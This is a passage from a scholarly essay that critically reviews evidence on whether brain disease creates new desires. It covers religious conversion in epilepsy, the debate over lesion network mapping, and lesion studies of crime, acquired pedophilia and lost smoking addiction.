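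The view has more difficulty explaining unusual desires, because turning up wanting has no effect on something the person did not already value. It also doesn't explain why the man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens gave up the music he had always liked and listened to Johnny Cash instead. A general increase in wanting could easily have intensified the schoolteacher's long-standing interest in pornography, but it could not have produced an attraction to children unless he already had some.

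The Parkinson's patients are informative because there are so many of them. If turning up wanting often created entirely new kinds of desire, unusual sexual interests should be common among patients who become hypersexual on dopamine drugs. Witt and colleagues describe exhibitionism, sexual interest in animals and other unusual sexual interests as rare in these patients. Patients may hide such interests more carefully than gambling debts, so the true rate is probably higher than reported. But as far as anyone can tell, most patients whose wanting increases have stronger desires for things people commonly want.

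The rare exceptions could be people who already had a weak interest, as the raised-wanting view would predict, or people who acquired the interest through learning. If a patient's wanting is abnormally high while he looks at unfamiliar sexual material, that material may gain value each time, somewhat as the shock rod did. The treatment would not have determined what he came to desire, but the desire could still be new. Researchers could investigate this by asking patients about a wide range of interests before they start an agonist, then recording both what they encounter and what they come to want.

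## The view that religious conversion in epilepsy is a response to new experiences

Someone on a dopamine drug may learn to value something new over months of repeated exposure. A single overwhelming experience might have the same effect much faster. During a seizure, or during days of psychosis after one, some people with epilepsy feel certain that God is present, and then become intensely religious. On the interpreted-experience view, their new religious desire comes from trying to make sense of that feeling.

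Hyperreligiosity is religious concern far stronger than a person's past or community would explain. It counts as a desire if it leads someone to pray, preach or seek out a congregation week after week.

### During, after and between seizures

Some people with epilepsy have religious experiences during a seizure or in the hours and days after it, and some are unusually religious all the time. Orrin Devinsky and George Lai reviewed the evidence on all three in *Spirituality and religion in epilepsy* (2008). Between 0.4% and 3.1% of people with partial epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, had religious experiences during seizures. After seizures, 1.3% of all epilepsy patients and 2.2% of those with temporal lobe epilepsy had such experiences. Devinsky and Lai gave no rate for lasting religiosity between seizures and noted that studies of it disagree.

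Experiences after a seizure are easy to misclassify because they may start days later. In postictal psychosis, a patient develops delusions or hallucinations after a seizure or a cluster of seizures. According to *Risk Factors for Psychosis Secondary to Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, the patient is often lucid for up to 72 hours before the psychosis begins. It usually ends within a few days but can last a month. A family might reasonably think a conversion that begins three days after a seizure is unrelated to it.

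The percentages are also based on very few people. In 1998 Ogata and Miyakawa reported on 234 people with epilepsy, 137 of whom had temporal lobe epilepsy. Three had had religious experiences linked to their seizures. They make up 1.3% of the 234 and 2.2% of the 137, so both rates for experiences after seizures apparently describe the same three patients. One of them also heard the voices of deities during her seizures, and one out of 234 is 0.4%, the lowest estimate for experiences during seizures. Later writers have mixed up the categories. For example, Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva (2015), in *Isolated Hyperreligiosity in a Patient with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, give 1.3% as the rate during seizures.

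Greyson, Broshek and colleagues (2015) tried to measure the rate more systematically in *Mystical experiences associated with seizures*. They asked 98 patients at an American epilepsy clinic to rate their seizure experiences on 16 statements about mystical states, such as a sense of unity with everything. An average of at least 4 out of 5 counted as a mystical experience. Nobody reached 4, and 85 patients averaged 2 or less. The 55 who remembered anything mostly described fragments such as fear, déjà vu, flashing lights or odd smells. Twenty-seven found the experience very hard to put into words, but only one scored high for joy or peace and only one for sacredness. Patients with abnormal activity in the temporal lobe scored no higher than the others.

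Even so, finding no cases among 98 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the result does not contradict the earlier surveys. Greyson and colleagues also relied on patients' often poor memories of their seizures. The clinic's neurologists did not refer patients whose psychotic symptoms would have made their interviews unreliable, and those patients may be the most likely to have religious experiences.

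Religious behavior during a seizure can occur without religious feeling. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva cite a Brazilian study in which 4 of 530 patients made the sign of the cross as an automatic hand movement. They had presumably made the gesture so often that a seizure could set it off, as seizures set off chewing or fumbling in other people.

### Three accounts

The American neurologist Norman Geschwind thought that temporal lobe epilepsy could gradually change a person's character. In *The interictal behavior syndrome of temporal lobe epilepsy* (1975), he and Stephen Waxman described patients whose sexual behavior had changed, who had become religious and who wrote or drew at great length. They attributed these changes to abnormal activity in the limbic system between seizures. The limbic system includes the amygdala and hippocampus and is important for emotion and memory. David Bear developed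 the idea and called it "hyperconnection" between the senses and the limbic system. On this account, ordinary events take on too much emotional significance. A patient may treat a trivial fault as a grave sin or see a coincidence as a personal message, and religious and moral concerns deepen as a result.

Geschwind's account resembles the raised-wanting view because it proposes a general increase rather than one new interest. But the patients' interest in sex typically falls, whereas it often rises in people on dopamine drugs. In Geschwind's account, things seem to matter more to the patients, which need not make them want more of those things.

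A second account traces conversion to a particular episode. Jeffrey Saver and John Rabin proposed in 1997 that a seizure in the limbic system can mark whatever the person is experiencing as supremely real and important. *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith* (Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a kind of emotional tagging. The person then has to explain why an ordinary moment felt like contact with ultimate reality, and will probably use ideas from their culture. A Catholic may conclude that she has met God, while someone with no interest in religion might decide that the episode was just strange and forget about it.

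According to a third account, epilepsy has no special connection with religion. Aaen-Stockdale (2012), in *Neuroscience for the soul*, argues that doctors selected the patients in the famous cases because they were unusual, and that many of them were psychotic or lived among very religious people. In a more sympathetic version of this account, nineteenth-century French psychiatrists thought that disability and isolation gave people with epilepsy a greater need for the consolation of religion.

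The accounts make different predictions.

| Account | What comes before the religious change | What else changes | What happens when the seizures stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion attaches to everything | Years of abnormal activity | Concern with many other subjects deepens | Religiosity fades if the abnormal activity stops too |
| The person explains an experience | One or more overwhelming episodes | Little, apart from what follows from the new belief | The belief can last |
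| No special link | Psychosis, a religious upbringing or hardship | Nothing specific to epilepsy | No particular effect |

### Testing the trait

Bear and Paul Fedio tested Geschwind's account in 1977 with a questionnaire on 18 traits, including religiosity, anger, humorlessness and a sense of personal destiny. Each patient and someone close to them filled it in. In a review of research on epilepsy and religion, Simpkins, Skidmore and colleagues (2008) report that the answers distinguished people with temporal lobe epilepsy from healthy people and from people with neuromuscular diseases.

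Critics objected that Bear and Fedio had not included people with other kinds of epilepsy, so the questionnaire might have been measuring the psychological effects of having seizures of any kind. A 1982 follow-up included them, and the patients with temporal lobe epilepsy still scored higher. Later results were mixed. A review of 16 studies found that the questionnaire identified patients with temporal lobe epilepsy in seven of the ten studies that tested them. But it could not consistently distinguish people with epilepsy from psychiatric patients, a serious problem for a supposedly distinctive syndrome. Bear and Fedio also linked the syndrome to the right temporal lobe, while the review found higher scores in patients whose seizures began on the left.

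Success on the whole questionnaire would not show much about religion anyway, because only one of its 18 traits is religiosity, and a patient could score high by being angry, sad and long-winded. Tucker and colleagues looked at religiosity itself in 76 people whose seizures began in one temporal lobe. They were no more religious than people with generalized epilepsy, which involves both sides of the brain from the start, or people whose attacks only looked like epilepsy. Simpkins and colleagues point out that the study used a general personality test that is not very sensitive to hyperreligiosity, so it could have missed a modest difference.

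Geschwind's account is also hard to falsify. He and Waxman suggested that patients who denied being religious might still have deep religious convictions. One patient had rejected religion because the clergy were not devout enough, and another feared that God would strike him dead if he entered a church. Both men do sound preoccupied with religion. But if both attending church and avoiding it can be signs of hyperreligiosity, researchers need to decide before the interview which answers would show that a patient doesn't have it.

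In *Religiosity and spirituality in patients with epilepsy* (2019), Rigon, Calado and colleagues gave 100 Brazilian patients and 50 healthy volunteers a questionnaire on spiritual experience, scored from 1 to 4. Both groups averaged 3.1. The 63 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy averaged 3.3 and the other 37 averaged 2.9 (P = 0.04), and Rigon and colleagues concluded that the temporal lobe may be important for religiosity. However, half of that gap exists because the patients with other epilepsies scored below the healthy volunteers. The patients with temporal lobe epilepsy scored only 0.2 points above the volunteers, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

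Patients who had lived with epilepsy for longer also scored higher, which might mean that they turned to religion to cope. Older patients scored higher too. Rigon and colleagues found no such relationship among the volunteers, but the correlations with age, 0.32 in the patients and 0.21 in the volunteers, are not meaningfully different in samples this small. Perhaps people in this part of Brazil simply become more religious as they get older.

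Other studies have had mixed results and do not settle the matter. *Religiosity aspects in patients with epilepsy* (Almeida Souza Tedrus, Fonseca and colleagues, 2015) reported that 159 patients scored higher for religiosity than 50 controls. Another study by the same group found no clear difference in spirituality between 196 patients and 66 controls. In the United States, Thomas Hayton and Laura Boylan found that people with epilepsy prayed less and attended services less often than the general population, according to Beliefnet's *Epileptics feel God but pray less often* (2002). Being unable to drive may make it hard for some patients to get to church, but it doesn't explain why they would pray less.

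Where patients live appears to matter more than whether they have epilepsy. Rigon and colleagues cite a comparison in which Brazilian patients averaged 3.11 on the same questionnaire and Lithuanian patients 2.45. That gap is larger than any they found between types of epilepsy. If temporal lobe epilepsy does make people more religious on average, the effect is small, although a few patients could still change a great deal.

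### Sudden conversions

The best-known examples of great change are in Dewhurst and Beard's 1970 paper *Sudden Religious Conversions in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, which describes six patients who converted or became religious fanatics after seizures. One, an Orthodox Jew, became a Pentecostal and then a Methodist, and walked the streets with a banner telling people to prepare to meet God. Others came to believe that they were the Son of God or that God had given them a special mission.

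These six were far from typical. Simpkins and colleagues write that the six came from a group of 26 patients with hyperreligiosity. Beard had earlier studied 69 people with epilepsy and a psychosis resembling schizophrenia, 38% of whom reported religious or mystical experiences. Since 38% of 69 is 26, the six converts were probably among these psychotic patients. Aaen-Stockdale notes that Dewhurst and Beard called such conversions uncommon and cited 17 other studies that had not reported any.

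Unlike the other five converts, one man stopped believing that Christ was divine and became an agnostic during his second episode of what he experienced as heavenly visions. This is easier to understand if he drew his own conclusion from an overwhelming experience than if seizures simply increased religious feeling.

Ogata and Miyakawa's three patients, all Japanese, also drew on their surroundings. One became a shaman, another heard the voice of Jesus, and the third joined four religions in succession, beginning with a folk religion that worshipped a god of water. According to Aaen-Stockdale, all three had had psychotic episodes and had a mother or mother-in-law who strongly influenced their religious lives. He takes this as evidence that epilepsy has no special link with religion. But it equally supports the second account, in which the family provides an explanation for a powerful experience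 caused by the seizure or psychosis.

Psychosis alone might explain how often these episodes occur. MedLink's *Epilepsy and psychoses* cites a study of 1,434 people with epilepsy, of whom 3.7% had had postictal psychosis. In psychotic disorders generally, between 38% and 91% of patients have religious delusions or hallucinations, depending on the culture and the study. If postictal psychosis were religious as often as other kinds, we would expect between 1.4% (3.7% × 0.38) and 3.4% (3.7% × 0.91) of people with epilepsy to have a religious episode after a seizure. Ogata and Miyakawa's figure of 1.3% is just below that range. The comparison is rough because the samples came from different countries and clinics, but there is no sign of an excess that would need a special religious mechanism to explain it. Epilepsy would still be a cause of these episodes, because it makes psychosis much more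 common.

In *An investigation of religiosity and the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome* (2006), Michael Trimble and Anthony Freeman compared 28 religious patients with epilepsy, 22 patients who expressed no interest in religion and 30 regular churchgoers without epilepsy. The religious patients were significantly more likely than the other patients to have had postictal psychosis and to have abnormalities on both sides of the brain. According to Simpkins and colleagues, the religious patients also reported more mystical experiences than the churchgoers and scored higher on almost every trait in Bear and Fedio's questionnaire.

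The patients' history of psychosis favors the second account, since many of them had been through experiences that called for an explanation, while their high scores on other traits favor Geschwind's account. Upbringing alone would not explain why their religious lives differed from those of ordinary churchgoers. However, Trimble and Freeman chose patients according to whether they were religious and asked about their past. To show that psychosis leads to religiosity, researchers would have to follow patients who are not yet religious and see whether they become religious after a psychotic episode.

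### A revelation during brain monitoring

In *God has sent me to you* (2016), Arzy and Schurr describe a 45-year-old factory worker in Jerusalem whose revelation began while doctors were recording his brain activity. He had had seizures since he was seven. He was an Orthodox Jew and kept the rituals, as most people around him did, but had no deep religious feelings or scholarly interest. His doctors had reduced his medication to provoke seizures and find where they began. The recordings pointed to the right temporal lobe, and a scan showed scarring there.

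Eight hours after his last seizure, he was lying in bed when he froze and stared at the ceiling for several minutes. He later said he had felt God approaching. He began to chant prayers quietly, looked for his skullcap, put it on and prayed more intensely. Then he shouted that God was the Lord. By his own account, God had appeared to him and ordered him to bring redemption to the people of Israel. He pulled the electrodes off his head and went around the department looking for followers. He had no definite plan but was sure God would give him instructions. Doctors diagnosed postictal psychosis and gave him an antipsychotic, and he recovered within hours.

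He seems to have had an experience and then interpreted it entirely through the religion he already practiced. But the first thing he reported was that God was approaching, and he never described a neutral feeling that needed explaining, so the religious meaning may have been part of the experience from the start. His ideas about redemption could also have been delusions that the psychosis produced directly rather than conclusions he reached. His mission lasted only hours, so it hardly counts as a lasting desire, and he did not convert in the usual sense of changing his religion.

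Arzy and Schurr compared 35 one-second segments of the recording from the start of the episode with 35 from several hours earlier. One pattern of fast activity, at 30–40 cycles a second, lasted an average of 180 milliseconds in the religious state and 3 milliseconds before it. They traced it to the left prefrontal cortex and suggested that the conversion had more to do with control processes there than with the temporal lobe. Discover's *The Neural Basis of Seeing God?* points out that Arzy and Schurr did not explain how they excluded electrical signals from the muscles and eyes. Tense scalp muscles produce activity at similar frequencies. Even if the signal came from the brain, it might reflect psychosis in general, and nobody recorded a patient with a non-religious delusion to test this.

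Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva's patient is better evidence that seizures cause such states, because his religiosity came and went more than once. The 40-year-old man arrived at a New York emergency department saying, "God is with me and I do not need doctors or medications." He tried to convert the staff to Islam and took every question as a challenge to his faith. His family said he had had a major seizure two days earlier and his religious thoughts had increased after it. He had had similar episodes before when he stopped taking his epilepsy drugs. He refused intravenous treatment as "antireligious poison" but agreed to take his usual tablets, and after three days he was back to normal.

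As with the schoolteacher's tumor, this pattern is better evidence of the cause than of how it worked. The man heard every question as an attack on his faith, which fits Geschwind's idea of emotion attaching to everything, but he could also have been defending a conviction that a seizure had given him. The doctors could not tell whether he was having a continuing seizure or a psychosis after one. Most such psychoses end within days, so he might have recovered without the tablets.

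One recent case is harder to explain by upbringing. *New-onset Post-ictal Hyper-religiosity Following Laser Interstitial Thermal Therapy* (Schmitt and Nobis, 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman whose doctors used a laser to destroy the part of her right temporal lobe where her seizures began. The seizures continued as often as before, but now religious delusions followed them. She became fixated on going to church, which did not match her earlier beliefs, and thought she was communicating with God and the devil. Her culture can explain why she thought of church and the devil, but not why she only began to do so after the procedure, since she had also had seizures before it, in the same culture and with the same family. Something about the seizures or the damaged tissue must have changed. Schmitt and Nobis suggest that the seizures had begun to involve a new network, or that the laser had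 damaged tissue that had been compensating for the disease.

### Saints and prophets

Writers on epilepsy often add historical figures to the list of cases. Simpkins and colleagues mention Saint Paul, Muhammad, Joan of Arc and Joseph Smith, but warn that nobody will ever know whether any of them had epilepsy. *Saint Paul, the Apostle, and the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome*, published in 2024, concludes that Paul probably had temporal lobe epilepsy and looks for traits of Geschwind's syndrome in his life and letters.

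Such diagnoses cannot show that epilepsy makes people religious. If a writer counts Paul's religious intensity, moral concern and long letters as symptoms of epilepsy, it is circular to use Paul as evidence that epilepsy causes those traits. There are no brain recordings, and the surviving descriptions come from believers or opponents who were not trying to record symptoms. The visions don't match the disease very well either. Aaen-Stockdale cites the neurologist John Hughes, who says hallucinations in epilepsy are nearly always brief and simple, such as flashes of light, unlike Joan of Arc's elaborate visions.

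Proof that a religious leader had epilepsy would do little to show that epilepsy made them religious. About 50 million people have the condition, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If it was equally common in the past, about seven in every thousand religious leaders would have had it by chance. Pope Pius IX had epilepsy, but it isn't needed to explain why he was religious.

### Faith that outlasts the seizures

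Bazarra Castro and colleagues describe a patient who kept her new faith after her seizures ended. She was a 53-year-old Spanish atheist with no interest in spirituality, and she had headaches and five or six brief spells of déjà vu a day. A scan showed a meningioma pressing on her right temporal lobe. Some weeks after starting an epilepsy drug, she began having a different kind of episode once or twice a day. For several minutes she was absolutely certain that God existed, and she felt safe, as though something had been revealed to her. She began to pray, bought a rosary and practiced religion daily.

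Surgeons removed part of the tumor, and the déjà vu and bursts of certainty stopped. She continued to pray every day. Her faith was calmer and more reasoned than before, without the overwhelming sense of God's presence.

The interpretation account would predict this. The feeling ended with the brain disturbance it depended on, but the belief she had formed in response could survive, just as a gambler may keep valuing casinos after stopping a dopamine agonist. A simple version of Geschwind's account fits less well, because it implies that her religious concern should have faded along with the abnormal activity. She had not been religious before, although a rosary is a natural thing for a new believer in Spain to buy.

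Still, a lasting conversion is only moderate evidence for interpretation. The surgeons had to leave the part of the tumor closest to a major artery and several nerves. Before the operation, a bundle of fibers linking the temporal lobe to the orbitofrontal cortex was thinner on the right than on the left, with 32% fewer traceable strands, and the report gives no later measurement. Permanent damage could therefore have sustained the new faith directly. Habit and the company of other believers might also keep someone praying after the original cause is gone. Her reasons for believing would be the most useful evidence. If she said she believed because of what she had felt during the episodes, that would favor interpretation much more than the fact that she still believed.

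Some details of the case are also uncertain. A 24-hour recording showed abnormal activity in the right temporal lobe but did not capture an episode, so nobody has confirmed that the bursts of certainty were seizures. The bursts were also rather long for an aura. The epilepsy drug is unlikely to have caused the episodes, because they had stopped after surgery while she was taking the same dose. But the report says in one place that the seizures resolved spontaneously, which makes it less clear that the operation ended them.

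Results from temporal lobe surgery are mixed evidence for this view. Simpkins and colleagues describe a patient of Devinsky's who preached to people around him and interrupted group activities to pray. After surgeons removed part of his right temporal lobe, his seizures stopped and he no longer had religious thoughts. One of Dewhurst and Beard's patients remained interested in religion after an operation on the left temporal lobe ended his seizures. The first patient's complete loss of religiosity would be surprising if every religious patient had been explaining a remembered experience.

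Simpkins and colleagues point out that most patients with lasting hyperreligiosity do not have religious experiences during their seizures. Some may have had them during a psychosis after a seizure, but others have probably had no striking experience to interpret. So there may be two routes to the same behavior. Some patients change slowly as everything comes to seem more significant, and lose their religious concern when the abnormal brain activity stops. Others have an overwhelming experience and keep the belief they form from it. With so few cases, this is only a plausible explanation of the evidence.

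Drug experiments give separate support for the second route. Aaen-Stockdale describes a study in which Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Fourteen months later, most still rated the experience among the five most personally meaningful of their lives, and 64% said it had increased their well-being or satisfaction with life. So a temporary chemical disturbance can have lasting personal importance. But the volunteers were already religious and, as Aaen-Stockdale says, naturally described the experience in religious terms, so the study does not show that one such experience would convert an atheist.

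### Measuring people before and after surgery

Nearly all of these cases depend on what patients or relatives remember about the patient's earlier beliefs. Cosimo Urgesi, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Spiritual Brain* (2010) by giving people with brain tumors a personality questionnaire before and after surgery. They used it to measure self-transcendence, the tendency to lose oneself in an experience, feel connected to something larger and accept spiritual explanations. Psychologists usually regard this trait as stable, but it rose after surgery that damaged the lower rear part of either parietal lobe. The parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the head, help people keep track of their bodies and the space around them.

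The rise in scores depended on where the damage was. Fear of death would not explain this, because it might make any cancer patient more spiritual. The speed of the change is also hard to explain by interpretation alone, because the scores rose soon after the operation, which left patients little time to build new beliefs around a strange experience. The damage may instead have made people feel less separate from their surroundings, and that feeling alone would raise some of the scores.

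The questionnaire did not measure whether anyone prayed more, joined a church or reorganized their life around a belief. A person could score higher on self-transcendence without acquiring any new desire. Researchers have since compared lesions in many patients to look for a brain network involved in religiosity, but the location of the damage alone would not show whether the damage changed belief directly or changed experience first. To find out, researchers would have to ask patients repeatedly in the weeks after surgery what they feel and what they believe, and see which changes first.

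## Does the place of the damage decide which desire appears?

If damage to one part of the brain can create a particular desire, patients who develop that desire should tend to have damage in the same place. If brain disease only weakens restraint, damage in many places should be able to weaken it, and different patients should pursue different things.

Researchers usually start with patients who share a behavior and ask what their lesions have in common. This alone can't show that the place of the damage decides which desire appears. Even if every patient who began to steal had a damaged orbitofrontal cortex, other people with the same damage might gamble, overeat or behave normally. Researchers would also have to start with patients who have damage in the same place and check whether they usually develop the same desire.

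The lesions do not share an obvious location. Among the 19 cases of acquired pedophilia that Scarpazza and colleagues collected, many patients had frontal tumors or dementia, but others had damage in both hippocampi, in the right pallidum, or in the brainstem and hypothalamus. This looks more like a general failure than a precise one. However, damage in one spot can also disturb distant regions connected to it, so scattered lesions might still disrupt a single network. Researchers can look for such a network with lesion network mapping.

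### How lesion network mapping works

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, applied the method to people who had broken the law after a brain lesion. They found 17 published cases with a clear timeline. Fifteen of the patients had no criminal behavior before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Nine lesions were in the medial frontal or orbitofrontal cortex and six were in the temporal lobes, but the 17 patients had no damaged region in common.

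The researchers traced each lesion from its published image onto a standard brain template. They then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find what the damaged spot normally connects to. Two regions count as connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together, or if one tends to rise as the other falls. This produced a connection map for each patient without measuring the patient's own connections.

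Next, they overlaid the 17 maps and counted how many lesions connected to each point in the brain. All 17 lesions connected to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. Finally, they ran a specificity test, comparing these maps with maps of 63 lesions that had caused four other neurological syndromes, to find the connections more typical of the crime cases.

### Why unrelated symptoms can give the same map

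Some regions of a healthy brain have strong connections to almost everywhere else, so a lesion nearly anywhere will connect to them. In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that this makes most published maps uninformative. They reduced the method, before any specificity test, to a short formula:

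map = sum of (M × C)

M is a table with one row per patient that marks the damaged regions. C is a table of the connections between all regions in healthy people, and it is the same for every symptom. Multiplying M by C picks out the rows of C for the damaged regions, and the sum adds them together. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the result approaches the sum of all the rows in C, which shows only how strongly each region connects to the rest of the brain.

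A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a brain has one hub and four outer regions, A to D. Each outer region has a connection of 0.6 to the hub, 1 to itself and 0.1 to each of the other three. Two patients with symptom X have lesions in A and B, and two with symptom Y have lesions in C and D. The table gives the average connection of each group's lesions.

| Map | Hub | A | B | C | D |
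|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom X | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Symptom Y | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| X minus Y | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The hub is the strongest point on both maps, although no patient had damage there and the two groups shared no damaged region. If researchers kept only the regions with a connection of at least 0.3 to every lesion, the two maps would be identical.

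Real maps show a similar pattern. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that a map from just 10 scattered lesions already resembled the general connection pattern (a correlation above 0.44), and that maps from 20 to 25 lesions resembled it more closely (above 0.62). They also reanalyzed 102 published maps for conditions as different as migraine, stuttering and schizophrenia. On average, each map correlated at more than 0.6 with 24 of the others. Where they had the original lesions, nine general features of the healthy connection data explained 93% of the variation in the maps.

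### Whether comparison groups solve the problem

In the example, subtracting one map from the other removes the hub. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard make essentially this reply, according to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026). Fox helped develop lesion network mapping and coauthored the crime study. The two reanalyzed their data in February 2026 and concluded that the maps are specific to each condition. Siddiqi said the critics had not run specificity tests.

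The critics discussed these tests but thought they added little. A large mixed group of comparison lesions behaves much like a random one, so in their view the test mostly repeats the earlier overlap step. They also simulated sets of 50 lesions unrelated to any symptom. When the lesions in a set overlapped even slightly, 64% of the sets passed both the overlap step and the specificity test.

The bottom row of the table suggests why, since its only positive values are at A and B, where the patients with symptom X had their damage. So a comparison can show that two symptoms come from damage in different places without showing that a shared network is involved. That would undermine many claims about networks, but the comparison would still help decide whether the place of the damage matters.

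Other researchers fall between the two sides. František Váša, of King's College London, told Askham that the critique raised real concerns but had not ruled out that the maps contain information about particular conditions. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, found in her own work that maps for unrelated conditions converge, but thinks the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for the full analysis. Aaron Boes, another of the method's developers, said in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* that researchers should use well-matched comparison groups and check whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients.

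In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlapped, and looked for places where the real map exceeded the random ones. Parts of the maps for visual problems, memory loss and stuttering passed this test. No part of the map passed for migraine, which had only 11 lesions, or for a mixture of 100 lesions from different conditions.

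This result is more encouraging than the critics' tests against random lesions, in which 70 of 78 maps failed. Both results could be right if only a minority of conditions have a distinctive network. The maps that passed also agree with known anatomy. For example, the map for visual problems picked out the visual cortex. None of the four conditions involves a new desire.

Some newer studies include such safeguards. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compares 21 cases with 97 lesions that did not cause somatic symptoms, and also with randomly placed lesions. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* instead selects regions by how well damage to them predicts a patient's performance. Applied to desires, this method would test whether a lesion's location predicts what the patient comes to want.

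### Crime and aggression

*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of lesions followed by new aggression. Only some of the three studies that bear most directly on new behavior ran a specificity test.

| Study | New behavior | Lesions | Comparison lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darby and colleagues | Crime | 17 | 63, from four syndromes |
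| Scarpazza and colleagues | Sexual behavior toward children | 19 | None |
| Miller and colleagues | Aggression | 61 | 716, from 22 syndromes |

The crime study meets the basic requirement, but its comparison group included only four syndromes, so a difference could reflect something unusual about those four.

Darby and colleagues repeated their analysis with 23 further cases in which the timing was uncertain, got nearly the same map, and took this as confirmation. But in 20 of these cases, doctors had found the lesion incidentally in someone already in prison. If some of those lesions had nothing to do with the crimes, including them should have weakened a map specific to crime. The researchers note that the original reports often attributed the crimes to the lesions, so the result is hard to interpret either way.

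Even if all these patients did share a damaged network, people commit crimes out of different desires. Twelve of the first 17 had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape and murder, while others had committed fraud or theft. Such different acts would fit a general loss of restraint, or a general change in how people value things, better than a particular new desire.

The map does not show which of those two possibilities is correct. The lesions connected to regions that are active when people weigh the value of options or work out what others are thinking, but not to regions for cognitive control, the deliberate steering of attention and behavior. This points toward altered valuation. However, Miller and colleagues found a very similar network in many of their aggressive patients and interpreted it as evidence of disinhibition, partly because it resembled a network that other researchers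 had linked to disinhibition in dementia. The crime study also did not test whether the patients' moral decisions or the distant regions on the map were abnormal.

The common network also depends on the kind of brain data. Dugré and Potvin (2022), in *The origins of evil*, took the same 17 lesions but replaced the scans of resting healthy people with 143 imaging studies of people with antisocial behavior. These studies compared brain activity during tasks such as looking at emotional faces. No region appeared in more than 5 of the 17 maps, and the lesions fell into four groups. Patients who were deceitful or showed little remorse tended to have maps that resembled the brain's response to gains, which might mean different damage leads to different problems. This evidence is weak because there were only 17 patients, the statistical threshold was lenient, and one group apparently contained a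 single lesion.

Miller and colleagues grouped their 61 lesions by the similarity of their connection maps. One group of 47 connected mainly to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal lobes. The other 14 connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes important for motivation and control. Of the 30 patients with reported crimes, 25 were in the larger group, which sounds like strong evidence that crime depends on that network.

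But the larger group contained 77% of all the patients, so about 23 of the 30 would be expected in it by chance. In the larger group, 53% had committed crimes, compared with 36% in the smaller one. A difference at least this big would arise by chance more than one time in three. The study also does not independently support the earlier crime map, because 29 of its patients had been in that research too.

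The specificity test against 716 other lesions is still good evidence that lesions followed by aggression are not scattered at random, but much weaker evidence that their location determines the form the aggression takes. The case descriptions showed no difference between the two groups in irritability, impulsiveness, remorse or sexual behavior, although many were brief.

### Acquired pedophilia

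Scarpazza and colleagues report that 18 of their 19 lesions (95%) belonged to one network. The network included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, areas at the back of the brain near the midline, and part of the right temporal lobe. If this network were specific to acquired pedophilia, it would be the best anatomical evidence that damage can create a particular desire.

However, the study did not compare these lesions with lesions that cause other symptoms. Van den Heuvel and colleagues' objection that 19 scattered lesions from patients with almost any condition might share a network therefore fully applies. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the analysis with three different groups of 25 healthy people. The choice of healthy volunteers therefore made little difference, but this did not test whether the choice of patients mattered.

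They also called the network specific because it did not appear in people whose pedophilia has no known neurological cause. They pooled 20 imaging experiments on 436 such people and found no consistently abnormal region. But those people had no lesions to trace, and the researchers had to use a different statistical method. The comparison may help distinguish the two conditions, but it can't separate acquired pedophilia from other effects of brain damage.

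The exact locations of the lesions are uncertain too. The researchers traced only two from the patients' own scans and six from published images. For another seven, they worked from written descriptions, sometimes with advice from specialists. The other four patients had frontotemporal dementia, which has no clear edge to trace, so the researchers used the areas that are typically abnormal in that disease. They therefore assigned the same lesion to all four, about a fifth of the sample, so those patients' maps had to agree.

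The clinical observation that many of these patients had frontal damage still stands, but disinhibited patients often have such damage. It would be better to compare these patients with people who became impulsive after a brain lesion but never showed sexual interest in children. Cui and colleagues recommend contrasting closely related symptoms in this way. They compared patients who were unaware of their paralysis with patients who were unaware of their blindness, and separated a shared part of the map from parts specific to movement and vision. If lesions did not differ between impulsive patients with and without the new sexual interest, the place of the damage would probably not explain that interest.

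### Lesions that end a desire to smoke

Brain damage may also remove a desire. Some smokers lose their addiction after a brain lesion, and Joutsa and colleagues mapped such lesions in *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit* (2022). Smokers may also quit because a stroke frightened them, so quitting does not by itself show that the damage removed the desire. Joutsa and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing patients whose addiction ended with patients who relapsed. Both groups had similar reasons to be frightened, so a consistent difference in where their lesions were would suggest that the location mattered.

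Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalyzed the lesions of the patients who recovered. The resulting simple overlap map correlated at 0.93 with a map made from 100 lesions with mixed symptoms, and at 0.71 with one made from 100 artificial lesions, so it is almost worthless as evidence of an addiction network. The published map based on the comparison between patients is somewhat better evidence, because its correlation with the general connection pattern was lower, at 0.63. Part of that map may be specific to smoking, but general features of the healthy brain explained an average of 79% of the variation in published maps of this type.

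If the finding holds up, it would be evidence that a lesion can remove a desire that people acquire, as well as an inborn one like the sexual preference that the male rats lost. To show that a lesion removed only this desire, doctors would have to check that the patient still wanted food, company and other rewards. Removing a desire may be easier than adding one. Smoking depends on memory, wanting and habit, so damage to any of them might end it, whereas a new desire needs something to be directed at.

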